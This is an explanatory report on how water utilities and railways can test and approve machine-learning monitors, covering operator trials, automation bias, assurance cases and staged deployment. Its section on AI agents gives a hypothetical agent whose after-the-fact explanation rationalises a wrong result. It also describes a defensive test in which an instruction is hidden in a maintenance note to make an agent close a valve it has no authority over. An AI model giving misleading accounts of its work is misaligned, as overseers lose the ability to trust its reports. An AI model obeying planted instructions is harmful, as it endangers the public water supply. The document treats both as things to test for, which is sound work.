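According to the agencies, clear roles help to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug 2026* warns companies against using an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Useful evidence identifies the reviewer, the decisions they can make, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next, and includes a record of what happened. For the pump, this could mean that the shift supervisor can lower a threshold at any time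 but needs the chief engineer's approval to raise one.

Guidance on what to do after an AI incident is less advanced. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced an internal report, IR 8621, on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, though the workshop's slides use "AI".) The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists future work, including plans to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, improve evidence collection, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, describes plans for separate workstreams on attacks and on misuse or malfunction. The second focuses on harm to national security and public safety, so it may help little with an ordinary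 missed fault.

### Testing oversight with the people who do it

A utility can run trials with its own operators, using recorded or simulated faults, to find out whether the people on shift can catch the model's mistakes. Logs and job descriptions don't show this.

Alarm load is the easiest part of oversight to measure. The pump monitor discussed earlier, with its 1% false-alarm rate, raised about 14 false alarms a day. A control room watching 500 such pumps would receive roughly 7,200 a day, or one every 12 seconds. EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarm systems, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator. Even well-trained operators could not provide effective oversight at 50 times that rate. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

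Operators must be able to respond before a fault causes harm. Suppose overdosed water reaches the first houses 40 minutes after a chlorine fault begins. The model takes 10 minutes to raise an alarm, a typical operator takes 12 to confirm it, and isolating the supply takes another 10, which leaves eight minutes. But if the slowest tenth of operators need 25 minutes to confirm the alarm, the supply is isolated after 45 minutes, five minutes too late. The utility should therefore base its pass mark on the slow responses, not the average.

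Correct overrides are harder to measure because the trial has to include cases in which the model is wrong. Suppose operators use the model to judge 50 recorded cases as fault or no fault, and the model is right on 40 and wrong on 10. A second group judges the same cases without the model.

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model is right (40 cases) | 38 | 34 |
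| Correct when the model is wrong (10 cases) | 4 | 8 |
| Correct overall | 42 | 42 |

Operators who saw the model's verdicts and operators who didn't both got 84% of cases right, but the model changed which cases the first group got wrong. That group went along with six of the model's ten mistakes, while the second group got only two of those cases wrong. The difference of four measures over-reliance. Without the second group, the utility couldn't tell whether the ten cases were simply hard.

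A model that is wrong in 20% of cases would be unusually poor. If it were wrong in 2% and operators behaved as they did in the trial, they would be right in about 94% of cases with the model and 85% without it, so some over-reliance may be worth accepting. But people may well check less carefully when errors are rarer, and a trial with many planted errors keeps them alert. A utility can partly avoid this problem by inserting a few test cases into normal shifts, as long as nobody can mistake them for orders to change the real plant.

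### What controlled studies found

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid missed an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The gauges were accurate and visible throughout. The students weren't professional operators, but watching instruments with a mostly reliable aid is close to what control-room staff do.

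A much more recent study, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations can help inspection staff. Workers at an electronics factory judged from images whether products had defects. One group saw only the AI's assessment, while the other also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced it. Across 9,600 assessments, balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with the heat maps (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a similar experiment, heat maps improved radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points across 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays.

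These are gains in correct decisions, which matter more than how much people say they trust the system. Results have differed on other tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve the combined performance of person and AI.

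The difference is probably how easily people can check the explanation. A factory worker can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a scratch. Track inspectors can check photographs of rails in much the same way, so heat maps seem promising for them. An operator who reads that a level sensor caused 55% of an alarm can't verify that from the number alone and needs something else to check, such as a second sensor or a crew on site. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI outputs in this way, and call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control environments.

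Staff who rely on a model over the long term may also lose the skill to run the plant without it, which a one-day trial can't measure. Repeating the no-model part of the trial every year with the same staff would show whether they are getting slower or less accurate.

The AI Act deals with over-reliance mainly through the provider, who must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the split of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. The utility, as deployer, controls shift lengths, the number of alarms per person and training, which probably affect over-reliance more than a warning in the manual. It is therefore in the best position to test its own operators, although the Act's wording does not clearly require it to.

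### When the monitor is an AI agent

Some newer systems use a language model as an agent, which chooses its own steps and calls other software to carry them out. An agent asked about low pressure might query the sensor archive, run a network simulation, read maintenance notes and draft a work order. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating loop in which the agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory. Errors can build up as the loop repeats. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and none are corrected, then a sequence of ten steps is entirely right only about 82% of the time.

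Replaying an agent's run also becomes a less reliable way to investigate failures, because the agent may take different steps the second time. Language models often aren't deterministic, and a supplier may update a hosted model without the utility noticing. The log therefore has to record what happened at each step. Al-Refai and colleagues call for traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and records of changes to the agent's memory.

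Suppose an agent checks the failing pump but requests the vibration history of pump 2 by mistake. It finds normal readings and reports no fault. When later asked for its reasons, it says the vibration was normal, which is true of the wrong pump. A reviewer can find the error only in the logged request, which includes the pump's number. Al-Refai and colleagues make a similar distinction between accounts that only rationalise an outcome and explanations that someone can test.

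The agent's permissions matter as much as its accuracy. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises how companies and other organisations responded to NIST's request for comments on securing agents. Common requests included a separate identity for each agent, access only to the tools its task requires, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and human oversight that increases with the risk. Many also wanted a deterministic layer, which is ordinary software that blocks forbidden commands whatever the language model produces.

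A utility can test such a layer on a copy of the system by instructing the agent to close a valve it has no authority over. The utility should also try hiding the instruction in a maintenance note, since attackers can plant text that an agent mistakes for an order. The layer passes if the control system refuses the command every time the agent attempts it.

Stopping an agent is also more complicated than ignoring an alarm. Article 14 requires a stop function that halts the system "in a safe state". If an agent is halted after shutting the main line but before opening the bypass, the district stays without water. Testers should interrupt the sequence after every step and check the state of the plant. Undoing an action restores a setting but can't recall water that has already left the works. For now, the simplest safeguard is to give monitoring agents read-only access, which fits the agencies'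 advice against using language models for safety decisions.

### Does the human in the loop only take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people with little control over an automated system often get the blame when it fails. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the responsibility and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A control room indicator showed the command to close the valve, not its position, and operators acted as if it were shut.

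If a night operator who watches 500 pumps and has 12 seconds per alarm misses one, the logs will show that the alarm appeared on the operator's screen and that nobody acted. Detailed logging could make matters worse, because it records the operator's every omission but may leave out the staffing decision that made omissions inevitable.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the factory workers and radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiments made better decisions when they had something they could check. But neither group had to catch a rare failure on a night shift, as control room operators may have to, so the objection is much harder to dismiss for control rooms.

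It is better to use operator trials to decide who is responsible for what than to remove the operator, because the model can't be held responsible and people do catch some of its errors. If most operators in a trial noticed a fault in time and had the authority to act, it is fair to ask one who missed it to explain. If the slowest tenth couldn't have acted before the water reached the houses, whoever approved the system with that staffing is responsible for those cases, and the approval should name that person. Operators' authority to override the system is also doubtful if they are penalized for using it, so a utility that disciplines staff for stopping a pump on a false alarm shouldn't rely on them to stop it when there is a fault.

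## Turning separate results into a decision to deploy

Whoever approves a monitoring model may have an overall score, recall figures for several disturbances, a calibration error, a test of the model's explanations and the results of an operator trial. These results often conflict, but the approver still has to decide whether to deploy the model. The approver can combine the results in a weighted score, set a minimum for each requirement, or build an assurance case, which is an argument from the evidence to a claim about safety.

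### Weights and minimums

In this invented example, a water company compares two models that monitor its pumps. Recall under shift is the share of winter faults each model catches after training on data from the rest of the year.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Recall under shift | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.845 | 0.875 |
| Score with weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for recall | 0.932 | 0.920 |
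| Minimum of 0.85 for recall under shift | Fails | Fails |

Model B scores higher when accuracy and winter recall have equal weight, and model A scores higher once accuracy has more than about 71% of the weight. At 80%, one extra point of accuracy makes up for four points of winter recall, a trade few engineers would accept if asked directly. A supplier that sees the results first can also propose weights that make its own model win.

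A minimum doesn't allow such trade-offs, and the company can set it based on the consequences of a missed fault. Suppose its pumps have two serious faults each winter and it can accept missing one about every three winters, which requires a recall of about 0.85. Model A would miss one every 1.7 winters and model B one every 2.5, so neither is good enough, although the weighted score would still have ranked one first. The company could use model B for most of the year and keep its manual inspections in winter, or ask for a better model.

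Minimums can look more exact than the tests behind them. A model would have to catch at least 47 of 50 winter faults to show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 85%. A good model is also more likely to fail by bad luck when there are many minimums. A model with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The company can limit this risk by setting minimums only where a failure could do serious harm, then using expected cost to choose among the models that pass.

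Some published schemes mix averages and minimums. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a specification from a German electrical engineering association, grades indicators from A to G and averages them into a grade for each criterion. It marks some indicators as "negative anchors", and a G on one of these fails the whole criterion. But the next step averages the criteria into broader values, such as reliability, without any anchors. Reliability has two criteria, one for design and one for operation. If each grade is one point worse than the last, an A for design and a G for operation average to a D, so a system that fails completely in operation can still get a middling grade for reliability.

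Germany's MISSION KI quality standard, which builds partly on the VDE specification, applies its minimum grades at the end of the assessment. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, a company describes its system, works out how much protection each requirement needs, and grades itself from A to D against a catalogue of evidence. Where the need for protection is high, the system must earn an A, and it fails if it falls short on any criterion. In the OECD's example of a model that optimises power distribution, transparency matters a lot, non-discrimination matters little, and reliability matters as it does for every system.

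A pass under the MISSION KI standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk, and external checks are optional. The standard is also meant for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold, so it excludes many of the monitors whose failure would matter most.

### A claim, its evidence and a doubt

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system in a particular use. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) recounts that engineers in several industries already used such cases, and that interest grew considerably after explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

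Suppose the water company improves model B until it passes the winter minimum, and now wants to stop its nightly inspection rounds. It claims that the pumping stations will be as safe at night with the model's alarms as they are with the rounds.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model catches at least 85% of serious faults in every season | A replay of recorded faults, with a separate result for each season |
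| Operators respond to its alarms in time | A trial with the company's own night staff |
| The high-water alarm still works if the model fails | An inspection of the wiring and a test with the model switched off |
| The company will notice if the model gets worse | A monthly replay of known faults and manual checks on a sample of pumps |

An engineer then points out that all the recorded faults date from years when staff made rounds every night. The staff cleared blocked screens and topped up oil, which prevented some faults and slowed others down. Without the rounds, faults may be more frequent, develop faster or take forms that the recordings don't include.

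This doubt defeats the claim even if every piece of evidence is correct, because the evidence describes stations that still had the rounds. It wouldn't change a weighted score or make the model fail a minimum requirement, since the figures stay the same. The company could answer the doubt by stopping the rounds at a few stations with good backup protection and comparing them with the others for a year. Or it could make a weaker claim, such as that the alarms and one round a week are as safe as nightly rounds.

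The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates railway safety in the United States, applied the same reasoning to automated track inspection. The equipment measures track geometry, such as the distance between the rails, and the agency doesn't describe it as AI. From 2018, the large freight railroads tested it, aiming to make fewer visual inspections, but several never went below the number the rules required. The agency points out that data from a railroad that hasn't cut its visual inspections can't show that cutting them is safe.

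An assurance case has no formula for deciding when its argument is good enough. A determined critic can nearly always raise another doubt, so someone has to judge which doubts are serious.

### Methods for building the case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system, including the risk they can accept, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component. For a model that looks for cracked rails in photographs, the six stages might go like this:

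1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the system needs from the model, such as finding every crack above a certain length before it becomes dangerous. They take the other inspections into account.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into targets that they can measure, such as 95% recall for cracks of that length, on wet rails and in poor light as well as in good conditions.
3. **Data.** They specify which photographs the model needs, collect them, and keep one set away from the developers.
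4. **Learning.** The developers train the model and record why they chose its type and settings.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test every requirement on the photographs the developers haven't seen, or prove mathematically that the model meets it.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the model on the inspection train. They check that the system stays safe when the model is wrong, or when an assumption such as a minimum light level no longer holds.

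A safety case links the evidence to its top claim. Hawkins and colleagues always require targets for both performance and robustness, and warn that relying too much on a single measure can produce systems that pass their tests but behave in unintended ways. They also want test results to relate to real operating conditions. A proof that a network tolerates small changes in pixel values, for example, is little evidence of how it will perform in rain.

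AMLAS takes the level of acceptable risk from the system's owner or regulator, so it can't settle a dispute about that level. It also focuses on models trained on labelled examples. Many infrastructure detectors learn only from healthy data, so their developers would have to adapt the data and learning stages of AMLAS.

DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) covers the whole system, not only the model. Users first describe the system, identify the interests of the people it affects and make some initial claims. They then plan how to support each claim, gather the evidence and evaluate whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. In an example from DNV's *AssuranceOps*, the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog depends on its vision model coping with poor visibility and its navigation system remaining robust in the same conditions.

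McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV found that they couldn't write the assurance case for an autonomous ferry as a single argument, because it needed too many steps and the companies involved didn't necessarily want to show each other all their details. They divided the case into modules linked by contracts, in which each party guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold.

For the pump monitor, the supplier might guarantee 90% recall on the assumption that all the sensors work. The maintenance team might guarantee to replace a failed sensor within a week. Both could keep their promises while the model runs for six days with a dead sensor and much lower recall. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore check the links as well as the modules by asking whether an assumption could be false even though the guarantee behind it holds.

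A toolkit can supply some of the evidence. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes the safeAI-kit from the German company IABG and illustrates it with a model that detects objects in images. IABG needs annotated images, information about the test scenarios and the ability to run the model, but it usually doesn't need access to the model's internals. IABG then reports on the data and on the model's performance, robustness, explainability and uncertainty.

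| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model | A safety case for the model | Independent testers check the requirements; the owner or regulator decides what risk is acceptable |
| DNV-RP-0671 | System description, stakeholders' interests, initial claims | An assurance case, often in modules | Whoever carries out the process, with trade-offs agreed between stakeholders |
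| safeAI-kit | Annotated images, test scenarios, a model to run | A report on five dimensions | IABG reports; the customer decides |
| MISSION KI | System description, protection needs, evidence for each grade | Pass or fail | The company itself, with optional outside validation |

Most of these methods let developers evaluate their own models. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe a more independent approach from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The assessment team includes specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system and its use. The team compares the training data with data from where the model will be used, reviews the code and, if possible, retrains the model. It then reports whether the model works as intended and is robust enough, and whether its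 developers understood and documented its limits.

Smith and colleagues say that access to the training data and design decisions greatly improves such an assessment. Many water companies couldn't afford their own assessment team, but several using the same product could share one. If the team's report covered only the model, each company would still have to check its own sensors, staffing and backup protection.

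### Running silently, then advising, then acting

Companies don't have to approve a model for its final role all at once. They can first run it silently beside the existing system, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. If the results are good, the model can start to advise operators, and later perhaps act on the plant. The water company might set these invented conditions for its 500 pumps:

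| Stage | What the model does | Condition for moving on | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Logs its verdicts, which operators don't see | One full year with at least 85% recall in every season and no more than 20 false alarms a day in total | None needed, since nobody relies on it; any change to the model restarts the year |
| Advising | Alerts operators, while the old alarms and inspections continue | Operators pass a timed trial, and a year's alarms have confirmed outcomes | The old alarms catch three faults in a month that the model missed |
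| Acting | Stops a pump within fixed limits, while a conventional trip remains in place | – | One wrong stop that interrupts the supply, or one fault that both the model and the trip miss |

At two or three faults per pump a year, a fleet of 500 pumps has about 100 faults a month. Silent running therefore suits large fleets best, although even a single pump soon gives a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. Silent running can't show whether operators will understand the alarms or respond in time.

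Recall is harder to measure once operators act on the model's warnings. If an operator replaces a bearing after an early warning, the pump never fails, and the correct warning may be logged as a false alarm. Staff therefore have to record what they find after every warning, even if they find nothing.

Some models should stop at the advising stage. But Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of DNV's practice, points out that giving a model more authority can reduce the overall risk if it does a task better or faster than people. Protecting a power line, for example, takes milliseconds, so a model that only advised an operator would be useless. In such cases, more of the evidence has to come from the silent stage.

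The Federal Railroad Administration set conditions of this kind for US railroads in a five-year waiver granted in December 2025. Railroads may cut visual inspections from two a week to one if they also measure track geometry automatically at least once a month. The industry had asked for two visual inspections a month. To keep the waiver, a railroad must find no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 of the more serious kind. If either figure exceeds its limit, the railroad must return to two inspections a week from the next inspection week. The agency refused the industry's request for a two-month grace period. It can also pause the waiver even for a railroad that has met every condition.

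These limits measure the condition of the track, not the quality of the equipment, so equipment that missed half the defects would make the limits easier to meet. Railroads have to check each reported defect on site, but those checks don't reveal the defects that went unreported. The agency's best protection is its right to run its own inspection vehicles over the same track and compare the results. A water company that copied this approach should base at least one condition for withdrawing the model on faults the model missed.

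The limits also depend on how a railroad groups its lines. A group with 500 miles tested exceeds the limit after one serious defect, while a group with 2,000 miles can have two without exceeding it. A bad line can therefore go unnoticed in a larger group, though the railroad also loses the waiver on more track if that group fails.

### Retesting after each update

DNV normally issues certificates for three to five years, but says that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI-enabled system. That seems exaggerated for a model whose settings stay fixed, because new readings don't change it. But its surroundings may change, and a supplier's update may effectively replace it with a different model. D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers trained identically except for the random seed behaved differently when the data shifted.

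Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. MISSION KI's results apply only to the version tested, and lapse if the system changes significantly, its purpose changes or its surroundings drift too far. DNV recommends dividing the case into modules so that its owners can reuse the evidence that an update doesn't affect. For the pump monitor, the work might look like this:

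- **New model weights or new training data:** replay every recorded fault and disturbance, then run the new version silently beside the old one.
- **A new alarm threshold:** recalculate the missed faults and false alarms, and repeat the operator trial if the number of alarms changes much.
- **A replaced sensor:** test the model on readings from the new sensor, and check whether the backup protection now shares it.
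- **A new pump or operating schedule:** check whether the conditions are still within the operational design domain, and collect new test data if they aren't.

Replaying recorded faults is mostly automatic, so it shouldn't delay an update for long. But a test set loses value if developers use its results to choose each new version, because they gradually fit the model to those faults. The company can slow this down by withholding the recordings from the supplier, telling it only whether the model passed, and adding new faults every year.

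Drift detectors can also trigger a retest, but they raise many false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examined several detectors over 30 days of monitoring. The population stability index, a common measure, raised an alarm nearly every day when each batch had fewer than 200 samples. A statistical correction for repeated testing reduced the false alarms of other detectors, but also made them less sensitive to real changes. Automatically withdrawing the model after every drift alarm would soon make it useless, so it makes more sense to replay the tests and check a sample of recent verdicts.

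### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory results can be a poor guide to how a model will perform under new conditions, even in the laboratory. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) tested leak detectors on a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water, under operating conditions that weren't in their training data. The main detector wrongly flagged 34.1% of the windows without a leak and missed 10.2% of those with one. If each window lasted a minute, that would mean about 490 false alarms in a day without leaks. A neural network with similar overall accuracy had a false-alarm rate of only 16.4%. According to the paper, these figures can't be applied to a working pipeline without a separate field study.

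Few published trials seem to compare an infrastructure monitor's laboratory results with its results in service. *Event-based Civil Infrastructure Visual Defect Detection* (2025) comes fairly close. It used cameras that record changes in brightness at each pixel to detect structural damage such as spalling, where pieces of concrete break away from the surface. Field recordings were scarce, so the training data came mostly from a laboratory, with a small number of field samples. The test data came entirely from the field.

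Detectors trained on both laboratory and field data did better in the field test than detectors trained on the few field samples alone. This is good evidence that laboratory data can help when field data are scarce. But the test compared two training sets, so it doesn't measure how much worse detectors perform in the field than in the laboratory. The test also used stored recordings, and no inspector had to make a decision based on the results.

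The US railroads tested automated measurement on working track, but their programmes didn't settle whether it can safely replace some visual inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that automated measurement had potential safety benefits, but a working group of its advisory committee met 11 times to review the programmes and couldn't agree on a recommendation. The railroads had tested different inspection frequencies, and several had never gone below the required number of visual inspections. The new waiver sets the same lower minimum for every railroad and requires each to report how far it has cut its visual inspections, so it should produce much more useful data. A utility planning its own trial could avoid the same problem by writing down beforehand which safeguard it hopes to remove and including a stage that removes it at a few sites.

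### Do the extra tests cost more than they save?

Testing delays the deployment of a model that might already be preventing failures, and it can require considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the process.

Supporters of automated track inspection have made this objection for years. Aii's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from an advocacy group that backed the waiver, reports that the regulator began refusing the railroads' requests in 2021. A federal appeals court later called its reasons for one refusal "arbitrary and capricious" and found that the railroad BNSF had evidence for its claims that automated inspection was safer and more efficient than visual inspection alone. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, urged the government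 to reject the industry's latest request because it would drastically reduce visual inspections.

A rough calculation can show when a test is worth the delay. Suppose a company has 100 serious faults a year, spread evenly, and misses 30 of them with its present methods. A new model would miss 10, so each month of delay leads to about 1.7 more missed faults. But the model may have a hidden weakness that makes it miss half of all faults in winter. If nobody noticed, it would miss about five more faults over three winter months than the present methods would. A one-month delay to test for the weakness is worthwhile only if the chance of finding it is above about one in three.

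The objection is therefore sometimes right, especially when a model replaces very poor methods, but staged deployment makes it much weaker. If the company lets the model advise operators while the old alarms and inspections continue, it gets most of the benefit early and can test for the winter weakness at the same time. The long delay then applies only to removing the old safeguards, the step that could do the most harm.

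### Box-ticking

Pass marks give people a reason to meet the mark rather than improve the system. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration counts a geometry defect when track isn't good enough for its speed class, so a railroad could get fewer defects on the same track by imposing a temporary speed limit just before the measuring run. The agency evidently expects some railroads to try this, because it forbids them to impose such a limit and then lift it without making repairs, and it can ask for maintenance records to check.

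Assurance cases can also fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed serious dangers. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise. DNV says that its approach "is not about adding paperwork", but DNV sells assurance services, and a company can complete any template without thinking.

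Pass marks are still useful, because a company without any could approve whatever it liked, but they work better when they are hard to meet without a good model. Someone other than the supplier can choose the test faults and keep them secret until the test. The company can also ask an engineer who had no part in the project to write the best argument against deployment, and require whoever approves the model to answer it in writing. That engineer needs the authority to delay the launch, or the exercise may become a formality.

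### Does everything reduce to performance?

People who think that only performance matters can accept nearly all the tests for monitoring models and still argue that every worthwhile requirement is really performance, measured in the right conditions. Many of the requirements do translate quite easily:

| Requirement | As a performance measurement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Share of faults caught in winter or with a frozen sensor |
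| Calibration | Share of alarms at 95% confidence that are real |
| Explanation | Share of faults that engineers locate within three checks |
| Human oversight | Share of the model's mistakes that operators correct in time |
| Accountability | Share of past events that an investigator can reconstruct |

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives this view some support by describing AMLAS safety requirements as always based on performance and robustness. This is slightly too strong, because Hawkins and colleagues make both compulsory but also allow other requirements, such as interpretability, if engineers can link them clearly to safety. An advocate of the performance view could reply that this link makes such requirements measurable.

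This is a good argument against relying on any property that nobody has tied to an outcome, but accountability doesn't fit the table well. An investigator might reconstruct all 20 events in a sample even if nobody at the company has a duty to answer for them. The logs also have to exist before an incident, when there may be no outcome to measure.

Showing that a model will work "in the right conditions" also takes more than a performance test. A test can show that a model catches 90% of the faults in a set of recordings, but someone has to argue that next winter's faults will be similar. Some failures, such as two layers of protection failing together, are too rare to measure directly, and others, such as a trigger planted by an attacker, are deliberately hidden. Evidence about these failures comes from wiring diagrams, records of the software's origin and knowledge of how the plant works.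 Even if a company calls all of this a prediction of future performance, it still has to collect that evidence, and a better performance test wouldn't replace it.
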